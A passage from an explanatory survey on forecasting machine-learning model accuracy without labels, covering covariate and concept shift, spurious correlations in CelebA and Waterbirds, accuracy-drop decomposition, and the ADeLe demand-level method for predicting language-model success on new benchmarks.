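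### Corruptions and new backgrounds

Synthetic corruptions, such as artificial fog, are almost pure covariate shift. Earlier papers most often tested their methods on these corruptions, which made forecasting look easier than it is.

Covariate shift can be large without making models hard to rank. The photographs in NICO++ come from six settings, such as grass, water and dim light. Models train on four of them and are tested on the other two. *NICO++* (2022), the paper behind the dataset, found that the dataset's covariate shift was comparable to that of PACS and DomainNet, but its concept shift was significantly lower than in the other datasets. Nine methods are effective on NICO++, five on PACS and two on DomainNet. Yu and colleagues think the low concept shift may explain why more methods are effective on NICO++.

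The term "concept shift" can mislead here, because people give a sketch of a dog the same label as a photograph of one. NICO++ estimated concept shift by fitting one model to the old data and another to the new, so its estimate depends on what those models learned as well as on the labels.

Accuracy can also be hard to predict under synthetic corruption. Only four methods are effective on ImageNet-C and two on TinyImageNet-C, a version with smaller images and fewer classes. Yu and colleagues tested both at only the most severe of five corruption levels, whereas the CIFAR sets include all five. When they varied the level, NI ranked models less well as the corruption became more severe. But severity can't be the whole explanation, because many methods also work on ObjectNet, where the shift is large because objects are photographed from strange angles.

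On PACS, Yu and colleagues also varied how they built the models:

- Pretraining: ATC, NI and COTT ranked models better if the networks had first learned from unlabelled images (MoCo) or from images with captions (CLIP) rather than from class labels. Yu and colleagues suggest that such networks are less overconfident. Agreement worked best with class labels.
- Architecture: most methods did worse on vision transformers than on ResNet-50, a smaller and older network. ATC was the exception.
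- Training: four methods designed to make networks more robust raised the average ρ from 0.55 to between 0.57 and 0.62. One of them, Mixup, which trains on blends of images, raised COTT's ρ from 0.64 to 0.83.

### Confident mistakes

CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, and the task is to say whether a person's hair is blond. Blond men make up only 0.85% of the training images, so models typically learn to use the person's sex as a clue (*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, 2025). In the experiments of *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, a network with ordinary training got 95.9% of all the photographs right but only 40.3% of those in the group where it did worst. Waterbirds has a similar problem with backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, according to *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*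 (2019).

For the new data, *ODP-Bench* uses only the group on which models do worst: blond men in CelebA, waterbirds on land in Waterbirds, and women who are ill in CheXpert. Across the three datasets, 12 of the 30 correlations are negative. A negative correlation is worse than none, because a developer who trusted the method would tend to choose the weaker models.

Yu and colleagues attribute the failure to overconfidence. A model that has learned to associate blond hair with women will confidently classify a blond man as not blond. If the models that rely most on this association are both the most confident and the most often wrong, ranking models by confidence will reverse their order of accuracy. Agreement between models doesn't help either if they have all learned the same shortcut.

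Benchmark data can't correct this, because they contain the same association. If blond men are also 0.85% of the benchmark and the network gets 40.3% of them right, they account for about 0.5 of the 4.1 percentage points of benchmark error. ATC chooses its threshold to match the total error, so it depends very little on how the model classifies blond men. In the toy problem of Garg and colleagues, ATC was right however often the spurious feature led to a wrong prediction, because two kinds of mistake cancelled out. ATC's ρ of 0.39 on CelebA and 0.05 on CheXpert suggests that they don't cancel on those datasets.

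Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a pneumonia detector that relied on marks specific to each hospital's X-rays, which predicted pneumonia because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. They note that validation and test sets often share the spurious correlations of the training data, so benchmark scores overstate how well a model will do elsewhere.

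#### A second cause: only one class

The strongly negative results for COT and COTT have another cause. Both methods assume that class frequencies have hardly changed, but every person in the new CelebA data is blond. Suppose 15% of the people in the benchmark are blond, and two models classify 100 blond men with complete confidence. Model A labels 20 of them blond and model B labels 50, so their accuracies are 20% and 50%. COT assumes that only 15 of the men are blond, so it counts 5 errors for A and 35 for B. It forecasts accuracies of 95% and 65%, which ranks the better model lower. COT's actual ρ on CelebA is −0.92.

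Yu and colleagues acknowledge that these tests may be unfair to COT and COTT. To see whether the other methods also fail when the new data contain only one class, they ranked models separately on each of the seven categories of PACS, such as dogs or houses. They used ATC, DoC, NI, MaNo and agreement, which don't need a variety of classes. The average ρ ranged from 0.64 to 0.79 across categories, with a mean of 0.73. The same five methods average 0.28 on CelebA, 0.29 on Waterbirds and −0.50 on CheXpert.

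This is good evidence that spurious correlations cause much of the failure, although the comparison is imperfect because PACS has seven classes and the subpopulation datasets have two. Each subpopulation pool also contains only 30 models, so a ρ between about −0.36 and 0.36 could easily arise by chance. The positive values for agreement and NI on CelebA are therefore no evidence that these methods work there, but −0.92 is far too strong to be chance.

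CelebA is technically a case of covariate shift, because the right answer for each photograph stays the same. A forecast from the model's outputs can still be unreliable, because its reliability depends on whether the features that the model uses keep the same relation to the label. In CelebA that relation changes, since very few of the faces that the network represents as male were blond in training and all of them are blond in the new data.

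### When the labelling rule changes

A person could see the problem with CelebA by looking at the photographs, but concept shift may not be visible in either the inputs or the labels alone. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives an example with two independent features, X₁ and X₂, that follow the same normal distribution. Apart from some noise, the label is X₁²X₂ in the old data and X₁X₂² in the new. Because the features are interchangeable, neither the distribution of the inputs nor that of the labels changes. But for an input with X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 2, the right answer changes from 2 to 4.

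Concept shift is probably rare in photographs, since people usually decide the label by looking at the image. It is more common in tabular data. A row listing a person's age, job and education leaves out much of what determines their income, and the missing factors differ from place to place.

Faulty data can have the same effect. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* studies a model that predicts which users of a music service will cancel. In one scenario, more users are inactive, and inactive users are more likely to cancel. In another, a data pipeline failure sets the recorded activity of half the users to zero, although many of them still listen every day. A recorded zero no longer reliably indicates an inactive user, so P(Y|X) changes for the recorded data.

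The paper compares importance weighting with a transport method that matches each new record to a labelled old one and gives it the old record's label, assuming that only the recorded features have changed. (COT matches predictions to labels instead.) The table gives the average errors in forecasting the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1.

| What changed | Forecast of no change | Importance weighting | Transport |
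|---|---|---|---|
| More inactive users | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Activity set to zero for half the users | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method is accurate only when its own assumption holds. When both changes occur together, forecasting no change works better than either method. Both scenarios reduce recorded activity, so a forecaster who sees only the new records can't be sure which row of the table applies, but an engineer can find out by checking the pipeline.

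#### How common is it?

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studied shifts in five tabular datasets from the US census and traffic records. It found 169 pairs of old and new data, mostly from different places, where accuracy fell by more than 8 points. Changes in P(Y|X) accounted for most of the drop in 87% of these pairs (80% according to the paper's introduction). *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025), a version of the same study, extended it to eight datasets and again found that shifts in P(Y|X) were the most common.

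Liu and colleagues also tested 22 algorithms, with 200 settings each, on seven of the shifts to see whether models' accuracy on the original data linearly predicts their accuracy on the shifted data. The drops in the table are for one well-tuned model, while R² is calculated across all the models.

| Prediction task and shift | Drop (points) | Part due to P(Y\|X) | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
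| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly young to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

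The line fits well only in the last two rows, where most of the drop comes from a change in the inputs. In the other five, a benchmark score is much less useful for choosing a model. But a larger share of the drop due to P(Y|X) doesn't always mean a worse fit, since the taxi data have the largest share and the best fit of the five. Liu and colleagues chose these examples to cover a wide range of concept shifts, and built the last one by changing the mix of ages, so the table doesn't show how often each case occurs in practice.

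*ODP-Bench* contains no tabular data. Its results, good and bad, come from images and text, where strong concept shift is less likely.

### Splitting a drop into its causes

The percentages in the table come from a method in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023). The method requires labels for the new data, so it explains a drop in accuracy that has already happened instead of forecasting one. Its typical user has enough labels to measure accuracy but too few to train a new model.

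How much of a drop in accuracy is attributed to the inputs and how much to the labels can depend on which change is counted first. The photograph classifier's accuracy falls from 90% to 68% when blurred images become more common and the labelling rule changes. If the mix of images changes first, accuracy falls 10 points to 80%, and the new rule then lowers it by another 12. If the rule changes first, accuracy falls only 4 points, to 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 50 = 86%, and the new mix then lowers it by another 18. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the new rule for blurred images lowers accuracy more when there are more of them.

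There is also a practical problem with the calculation that starts from the inputs. It requires the model's accuracy on the new inputs under the old rule, and nobody can measure that for kinds of input that the benchmark lacks. Cai and colleagues therefore compare the two rules on a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both datasets:

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

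Here p and q are the frequencies of input x in the benchmark and in the new data. Let A_old and A_new be the model's accuracy under the old and new rules on a given mix of inputs, with P for the benchmark's mix and Q for the new one. Then

degradation = [A_old(P) − A_old(S)] + [A_old(S) − A_new(S)] + [A_new(S) − A_new(Q)]

The middle bracket is the part due to the labels, and the outer two are due to the inputs. For the photographs, S works out at 64% sharp and 36% blurred images, which gives these steps:

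| Mix of images | Labelling rule | Accuracy | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark (20% blurred) | Old | 90.0% | |
| Shared (36% blurred) | Old | 86.0% | 4.0 points, inputs |
| Shared (36% blurred) | New | 78.8% | 7.2 points, labels |
| New data (60% blurred) | New | 68.0% | 10.8 points, inputs |

The change in inputs accounts for 14.8 points of the drop and the change in labels for 7.2 points, or 33%. Liu and colleagues would classify this as mainly a shift in the inputs, even though the new rule lowers accuracy on the new images by 12 points. Their percentages therefore depend partly on convention. Cai and colleagues report that other reasonable definitions of S led to similar conclusions in their own experiments.

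With real inputs, Cai and colleagues reweight both datasets towards S, using a second classifier to estimate the weights as in importance weighting.

The three parts of the split suggest different remedies. In one experiment, Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether people had a job. It was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland, and they attributed much of the drop to a change in P(Y|X). They had deliberately left education out of the data, and people in Maryland are more educated on average. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia alone, it reached 70% in Maryland. So whether a change counts as concept shift depends on which features the data includes, and adding the right one can turn it into covariate shift.

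In another experiment, the training data contained only people aged 25 or younger, and the model was 66% accurate on the general population. Most of the drop in accuracy was in the last part, which covers inputs that are rare or absent in the benchmark. New training data from all ages raised accuracy to 73%. When young people were only overrepresented in the training data, the first part was larger, and reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

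The split can also use the model's own features instead of the raw inputs, which tests the relation between features and labels that failed in CelebA. Cai and colleagues tried this on satellite images with a network trained to give old and new images similar features. Compared with an ordinary network, less of its drop in accuracy came from changes in the features, as its designers intended, but much more came from a changed relation between the features and the labels. It was no more accurate on the new images than the ordinary network.

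*SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of split coarse-grained because it doesn't identify the people or cases behind the drop. Liu and colleagues had already extended the split with a decision tree that looks for the groups responsible. When they compared California with Puerto Rico, the relation between features and income differed most for college graduates in business and education jobs.

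For a forecaster, splitting past accuracy drops into parts due to changes in P(X) and in P(Y|X) is mainly useful for testing assumptions. If a bank finds that its last three drops came mostly from changes in P(Y|X), it has little reason to trust a forecast that assumes covariate shift when predicting the next one.

### Differences too small to rank

A forecast can also fail because there is little to predict. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, tried to rank datasets by how accurate a text classifier would be on each. The classifier labelled tweets from 15 US cities as offensive or inoffensive, and Amazon reviews from 15 product categories by sentiment. The researchers gave a second model, the error predictor, examples of the classifier's right and wrong answers from one city or category, and used it to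 predict which answers would be wrong in the others. They then ranked the datasets by the share of predicted errors. The table shows the average ρ.

| Method | 15 cities | 15 product categories |
|---|---|---|
| Error predictor: Gemma 3 12B | 0.64 | −0.02 |
| Error predictor: Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Error predictor: GPT-4o mini | 0.53 | −0.09 |
| Error predictor: RoBERTa | 0.42 | −0.06 |
| Error predictor: linear model | 0.13 | 0.35 |
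| Average confidence of GPT-4o mini | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Semantic drift | 0.04 | 0.30 |

Most methods did much better on cities than on product categories. Rammouz and colleagues attribute this to the spread of true accuracy, which had a standard deviation of 2.8 points across cities and 1.5 across product categories. If accuracies follow a bell curve, two random cities differ by about 3 points on average and two random categories by less than 2, so a small forecast error is enough to put two categories in the wrong order.

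To test the explanation, they created artificial differences in accuracy, starting with perfect answers in one domain and adding more and more errors in each of the others. As the gap between the best and worst domains widened, the correlations rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.8. Rankings were more stable when the added errors fell on texts that the error predictor had already marked as likely mistakes. A reliable ranking therefore needs real differences in accuracy and an error predictor whose predictions match the classifier's actual failures.

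The spread can't explain everything in the table, since the linear model and semantic drift did better on the product categories. Rammouz and colleagues suggest that simple cues, such as positive and negative words, carry over well from one kind of product to another. The predictor that is right most often about single texts is also not always the best at ranking. On the tweets, GPT-4o mini predicted errors most accurately, at 82.5%, but Gemma and Llama ranked the cities better. The classifiers were right about 81% of the time on average, so a predictor that never predicted a mistake would have been about 81% accurate but unable to rank the cities.

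The spread of accuracy among models may also partly explain why only four of the ten methods in *ODP-Bench* are effective on CIFAR-10.1, compared with nine on CIFAR-10-C. CIFAR-10.1, a re-made test set, is a much milder shift than heavy corruption, and accuracy on it follows accuracy on the original benchmark almost perfectly over a wide range of models. But the 57 networks in *ODP-Bench* are fairly modern, and their accuracies on CIFAR-10.1 may be too close together to rank well.

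## Task features and the performance of language models on new benchmarks

The classifiers in the earlier sections mostly learned one task from one known dataset, so a forecaster could compare new data with the training data. This is rarely possible with large language models. Developers train them on very large collections of text that they usually don't publish, and people use the same model for medical questions, contracts and computer programs. Nobody outside the developer can tell whether a question comes from the training distribution, and the question may have been in the training text.

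Researchers collect a language model's right and wrong answers on some benchmarks, fit a predictor to those answers, and test the predictor on a benchmark they withheld. They call the withheld benchmark "new" because they did not use it to fit the predictor, although the language model may have been trained on similar questions.

A model's overall score on one benchmark doesn't help much in predicting its accuracy on another. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scores 79.8% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. That score doesn't show which problems the model will solve, and it is a poor guide to the model's scores on other mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy on the line uses benchmark scores to compare many models on the same new data. Here the forecaster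 has one model and many sets of questions, and so has to measure something about the questions.

Earlier researchers used regression to predict performance. Mengzhou Xia and colleagues (2020) predicted the results of language-processing experiments from features of the datasets, and Qinyuan Ye and colleagues (2023) applied regression to BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2025) describes such work as filling in the empty cells of a table of results. Researchers have to design the features by hand, and the table must already contain other results for the same tasks, which a newly written benchmark does not have.

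### Demand levels

ADeLe, short for Annotated Demand Levels, avoids this problem by rating every question on the same scales, whatever benchmark it comes from. Zhou and colleagues introduced it in their 2025 preprint, and Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) published the final version in *Nature* under the same title. It has 18 rubrics, each a written guide to rating how much of one thing a question requires:

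- Eleven cover mental abilities, such as logical reasoning, understanding text and working out what other people believe.
- Five cover knowledge of the natural, applied, formal and social sciences and of everyday life.
- Two cover other sources of difficulty. Atypicality is how unlikely it is that the question has appeared elsewhere. Volume is how long a competent person would need to answer it. (Ten easy additions in one question are harder to get entirely right than one, but they require no more skill at arithmetic.)

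The rating, called a demand level, runs from 0 to 5+, with three example questions for each level. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues place a question at level l if a group of 10ˡ people would have about a 95% chance of including somebody who gets it right. By that rule, about 26% of people could answer a question at level 1, 3% at level 2, 0.3% at level 3 and 0.03% at level 4.

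This is only a rule of thumb, because the ratings come from reading the questions and not from testing thousands of people. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to make the scales more reliable by starting from questions that people have answered. It estimates what share of the world's population would get each one right and converts that share into a level.

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, give 18 ratings to each of 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, for a total of 289,944 ratings. Each question also has a nineteenth number, unguessability, which is the chance of guessing wrong, such as 75% for a question with four options. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample of the questions and then agreed on a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

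GPT-4o was also one of the models whose answers the researchers wanted to predict, so its ratings might just reflect how hard the questions are for GPT-4o. There is decent evidence against this. Where its ratings differed from the human consensus, GPT-4o was hardly more or less likely to get the question wrong (the average correlation was −0.06). Forecasts based on ratings by DeepSeek-V3, a model from another company, were also almost as good.

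The ratings show why a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it requires. The Civil Service Examination benchmark is supposed to measure logical reasoning, but its questions also make considerable demands on knowledge and most of the other abilities, so a model could fail them without being bad at logic.

### Abilities

Zhou and colleagues then measured 15 language models on the same 18 scales. They ran each model on all the questions and, for each scale, plotted its share of right answers at each demand level. A model might fail a question at level 2 for natural science because it is also at level 5 for logic. To limit this, they used a question for a given scale only if none of its other demands was higher than its demand on that scale. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the points. The model's ability on each scale is the demand level at which the curve passes 50%.

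Llama-3.1-405B, Meta's largest Llama model, has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. It should therefore get about half of such questions right at level 4.3, more at level 3, and fewer at level 5.

A model's ability should carry over to new benchmarks better than its accuracy does. Llama got 62% of the natural-science questions right. Repeating each of the 699 level-5 questions 500 times would lower its accuracy to below 40%, but would not change its success rate at each level or its ability. Similarly, the photograph classifier's overall accuracy falls when blurred images become more common, although it does as well as before on each kind of image.

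The benchmark sorts images into two groups, with no separate group for those with heavier blur. On a demand scale, those images would have a higher level, and the fitted curve would predict a lower success rate for them.

All this assumes that a model's chance of success depends on the demand levels and not on which benchmark the question comes from. This is the covariate shift assumption with demand levels in place of inputs.

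### A question set against a model

One rated medical question is about a 58-year-old man. Its demand levels are 5 for applied-science knowledge (which includes medicine), 4 for natural-science knowledge, and 3 each for comprehension, logical reasoning and atypicality. The other 13 levels are 2 or lower.

The simplest forecast compares each demand d with the model's ability a and turns the difference into a probability:

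σ(a − d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − d)))

The table does this for four of the demands. The ability of 4.3 is Llama's, and the other three are invented for the example.

| Demand | Level | Ability | Chance of success on this demand alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied-science knowledge | 5 | 4.0 | 27% |
| Natural-science knowledge | 4 | 4.3 | 57% |
| Logical reasoning | 3 | 5.0 | 88% |
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | 5.0 | 95% |

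A person looking at this table would expect the model to fail, and would know why: it probably doesn't know enough medicine. Getting one number out of it is harder. Zhou and colleagues combine the 18 chances s, together with the chance of guessing right, in a generalised mean:

S = ( (1/19) Σ sᵢʳ )^(1/r)

With r = 1 this is the ordinary average, and a lower r gives more weight to the weakest entries. Of the three values tested, r = 0.25 ranked questions best, with an average AUROC of 0.757. But it gives 62% for the four chances in the table, and including the many easy demands would raise this further. These estimates are too high because a question usually requires all of its abilities at once, so good logic can't make up for missing medical knowledge. The formula's calibration is correspondingly poor, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.106.

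### The assessor on withheld benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues get better forecasts by training a separate assessor for each of the 15 language models, using only that model's right and wrong answers. Each assessor is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It uses a question's 18 demand levels and unguessability to predict the probability that the language model will answer correctly.

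They compared it with two assessors that work from the wording of the question. One is a random forest whose input is the average of the question's word embeddings. The other is Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, fine-tuned to predict success. Fine-tuning took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each language model, while the forest that uses demand levels took four seconds on a laptop chip, not counting the time GPT-4o took to rate the questions.

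The first test used questions from the same tasks as the training questions. The second withheld whole tasks, and the third withheld whole benchmarks. The table gives the preprint's averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate models.

| Test questions | Demand levels: AUROC | ECE | Word embeddings: AUROC | ECE | Fine-tuned Llama: AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tasks | 0.839 | 0.011 | 0.805 | 0.032 | 0.840 | 0.043 |
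| Withheld tasks | 0.810 | 0.022 | 0.740 | 0.047 | 0.788 | 0.075 |
| Withheld benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.037 | 0.480 | 0.114 | 0.692 | 0.121 |

The *Nature* version has practically the same AUROCs for demand levels: 0.838, 0.811 and 0.747.

On familiar tasks, predictions based on demand levels are better calibrated than the fine-tuned model's, but they rank the questions no better. They rank questions better than the fine-tuned model only as the questions become less familiar.

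On withheld benchmarks, the assessor that uses word embeddings does slightly worse than guessing, and its AUROC for GPT-4o is only 0.40. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the two text-based assessors rely more on spurious features. An assessor may make the same mistake as an image classifier that uses grass to recognize cows. If the training benchmarks contain easy questions about dates, for example, it may predict success whenever a question mentions a date, and then be wrong on a benchmark where such questions are hard.

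In *ADeLe*, its own account of the work, Microsoft claims about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on new tasks. That figure matches the AUROC of 0.882 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, but AUROC is not a measure of accuracy. On withheld benchmarks, the AUROC for GPT-4o was 0.826.

The average of the assessor's probabilities over a benchmark is a forecast of the model's accuracy on it. The low ECE of 0.037 is encouraging for such forecasts, but it doesn't mean that they are within 4 points. If an ECE bin mixes questions from two benchmarks, forecasts that are 10 points too high on one and 10 points too low on the other can look perfectly calibrated.

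#### Are 18 scales necessary?

In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues describe a much simpler alternative, a random forest trained only on GPT-4o's rating of each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. They also tried several subsets of the demand levels.

| Inputs to the assessor | Same tasks | Withheld tasks | Withheld benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 demand levels and unguessability | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
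| The six most important of these | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| One difficulty rating | 0.729 | about 0.70 | about 0.70 |

The single difficulty rating predicts almost as well on new benchmarks as on familiar ones, and the full set's advantage over it shrinks from about 0.11 to 0.05. On new benchmarks, the single rating is also about as good as the fine-tuned Llama. The six-input version does nearly as well as the full one, but the comparison slightly overstates its performance because the researchers chose the six inputs after training on the whole collection.

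Most of what transfers to a new benchmark therefore seems to be the general difficulty of the questions, plus a few specifics. The full set is still useful because it is better calibrated on withheld benchmarks than the single rating (an ECE of about 0.04 against 0.09) and can indicate a missing ability. A single rating can't represent a model that is strong in one area and weak in another. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of the preprint's co-authors, mentions systems that handle advanced mathematics but struggle to play Pokémon.

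#### Why the forecasts get worse

The preprint gives two explanations for the decline on withheld benchmarks. First, 20 benchmarks don't contain enough combinations of demands, so a withheld benchmark often has combinations that weren't in the assessor's training data. Second, there are too few extremely hard questions for the strongest models, which still get many level 5 questions right, so the assessor has few of their failures to learn from.

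If the second explanation is right, the decline should be largest for the most accurate models. We can check this against the preprint's results for individual models. In the table, a reasoning model means a model trained to write out a long chain of steps before it answers, and the R1 models are small networks trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Reasoning model | Accuracy | AUROC, same tasks | AUROC, withheld benchmarks | Decline |
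|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | Yes | 84% | 0.853 | 0.710 | 0.143 |
| GPT-4o | No | 71% | 0.882 | 0.826 | 0.056 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Yes | 70% | 0.828 | 0.691 | 0.137 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | No | 68% | 0.870 | 0.818 | 0.052 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Yes | 56% | 0.813 | 0.676 | 0.137 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | No | 46% | 0.820 | 0.786 | 0.034 |

GPT-4o, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Llama-3.1-405B are about equally accurate, but the decline for the reasoning model is more than twice as large. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gets 44% of the questions wrong, so its assessor has plenty of failures to learn from, and it declines as much as the 14B model. A shortage of hard questions can't be the main reason. (The pattern isn't perfect. The smallest reasoning model, with 1.5 billion parameters, declines by only 0.076.)

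Poor coverage is a better-supported explanation. Zhou and colleagues also trained one assessor on the answers of all 15 models together. This gave it 15 times as many answers but no new questions, and its AUROC on withheld benchmarks was 0.735, no better than before. One would expect this result if the training questions lack variety. Zhou and colleagues hypothesise that a collection covering the space of demands well would make the forecasts as good as those for familiar tasks, but they haven't shown it.

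Poor coverage alone doesn't explain why predictions worsen most for reasoning models, since every assessor was trained on the same questions. A likely reason is that writing out steps helps much more on some benchmarks than on others with similar demand levels. The relation between demands and success would then differ between benchmarks, whereas the method assumes it stays the same. More benchmarks would help with this problem only if they revealed another feature that explains the difference.

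#### Newer models

All 15 models date from January 2025 or earlier, and today's models are far stronger. If a model answers nearly every question in the collection correctly, its curve does not fall to 50% within the range of the data, so its ability has to be extrapolated. Zhou and colleagues propose to re-rate all questions at 5+ on an extended scale from 5 to 10+, and to add much harder questions. The old ratings would stay valid, which is an advantage over starting again with a new benchmark.

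Other researchers have begun to use the ratings. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which covers measuring a model's propensities as well as its capabilities, represents each prompt by its 18 demand levels. The supplement also mentions PredictaBoard, a test by Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues that scores a language model together with a method for predicting its mistakes. PredictaBoard would allow ADeLe's assessor to be compared with its rivals on the same questions.

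### Forecasting a score from a description

ADeLe requires a benchmark's questions, but someone deciding whether to build a benchmark has only a plan. They may want to know whether the questions would be far too easy or too hard. Park and colleagues tested how well a language model can forecast scores from such a plan.

EvalCast is a collection of 2,290 published scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o on a wide range of datasets. For each score, a language model described the task, data source, scoring method and prompt style, but left out the dataset's name and all results. Other language models then read the description and forecast the score on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers checked 60 descriptions by hand and found that none revealed the score and only one revealed the dataset's identity.

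The table gives mean absolute errors in points.

| Forecaster | Scores from 2023–2024 | Scores from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all the scores | 21.4 | 23.0 |
| Scores of datasets with similar descriptions | 19.9 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5 | 14.7 | 14.8 |

GPT-5 clearly does better than always guessing the mean score, even though that baseline has a slight advantage because a real forecaster wouldn't know the mean in advance. But an error of 15 points is large, more than the 12-point gap between the two versions of the photograph example (80% and 68%). People find this hard too. Seven doctoral students who forecast 20 scores each were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 21.7 for guessing the mean.

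GPT-5 might have read the results during its own training. The 2025 scores appeared after its training data ended, and its error on them was no larger. Park and colleagues also had it forecast 79 scores from 52 papers that had only just come out. Its error was 15.0 points, or 14.1 when it could search the web, while the average of the scores was off by 25.5. Memory of published results is therefore unlikely to explain much of its success. (With web search, GPT-5 also forecast the error that the researchers would report for their own method: 16.0 points, when the true figure was 14.7.)

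#### Order is easier than level

Park and colleagues then compared pairs of subsets from the same dataset, such as two topics, with the same paper, model and scoring. GPT-5 put the pairs in the right order much more often than chance, especially when the true scores were far apart. Qwen3-32B's errors were only 4 or 5 points larger than GPT-5's, but its share of correctly ordered pairs was nearly 20 percentage points lower.

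Predicting the order of the subsets is easier because many forecasting errors affect both. For example, misjudging how strict the scoring is would move both forecasts in the same direction.

Park and colleagues attributed 34 of the 100 worst accuracy forecasts to staying too close to the score expected from random guessing, and 32 to underestimating how errors build up over several steps. If its errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish only 59% of five-step problems without a mistake. Volume in ADeLe is meant to capture a similar effect.

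In another experiment, they changed only the number of answer options in 50 descriptions. GPT-5's forecasts fell by an average of 15.6 points as the number rose from 2 to 20. It makes sense that the forecasts fell, but nobody ran GPT-4 on the altered tasks to see whether its score would fall by as much.

All the forecasts are for two models from one company. The descriptions also come from finished papers, and a plan for a benchmark that hasn't been built would probably be vaguer. The method is good enough to choose which of several possible benchmarks to build first, but it can't replace running the model.

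### Asking the model, and looking at its answers

A forecaster who has the language model and the unlabelled questions can use the model's own outputs, most obviously by asking it how well it will do. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate. The overestimate tended to be smaller for more capable Claude models, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

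In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) compared asking with several alternatives. They studied predictions from tables, such as whether a hospital will readmit a diabetic patient. The language model reads one row as text and gives the outcome a probability, called a risk score, without having seen any labelled rows. The study covers 31 datasets, and the models also predicted some of the other columns in each, for a total of 316 tasks.

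The median AUROC over the 31 main tasks was 0.72 for GPT-4o mini and 0.71 for Llama-3.1-8B, but some tasks were above 0.9 and others were no better than guessing. Knowing which dataset a task came from was little help in predicting performance. Differences between datasets accounted for only 19% of the variance in GPT-4o mini's AUROC, and the rest was between columns of the same dataset. A model that predicts people's income well from a survey may therefore not predict their health well from the same survey.

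Part of this variation arises because some outcomes are hard for any method to predict. When Ren and colleagues divided the model's AUROC by that of a conventional predictor trained on labels, the dataset accounted for 53% of the variance in this ratio. So language models seem to be better at some subjects than others, but knowing the subject isn't enough to forecast how well a model will do on a particular outcome.

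They tried these label-free signals:

- Asking: the model reads a description of the task and predicts its own AUROC, or rates its confidence.
- Average confidence: the model's stated confidence on each row, or how close its risk scores are to 0 or 1, averaged over the rows.
- Other columns: the model's AUROC at predicting the known columns of the same table.
- Spread: the standard deviation of its risk scores, or of its stated confidence.

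The standard deviation of the risk scores was the best predictor of the true AUROC for all four models in the study, with an R² of 0.605 for GPT-4o and 0.270 for Llama-3.1-8B. Asking the model helped somewhat with GPT-4o, the strongest of the four, but was almost useless with the smaller models. Performance on the other columns was a poor predictor for every model, as expected given how much columns of the same table differ.

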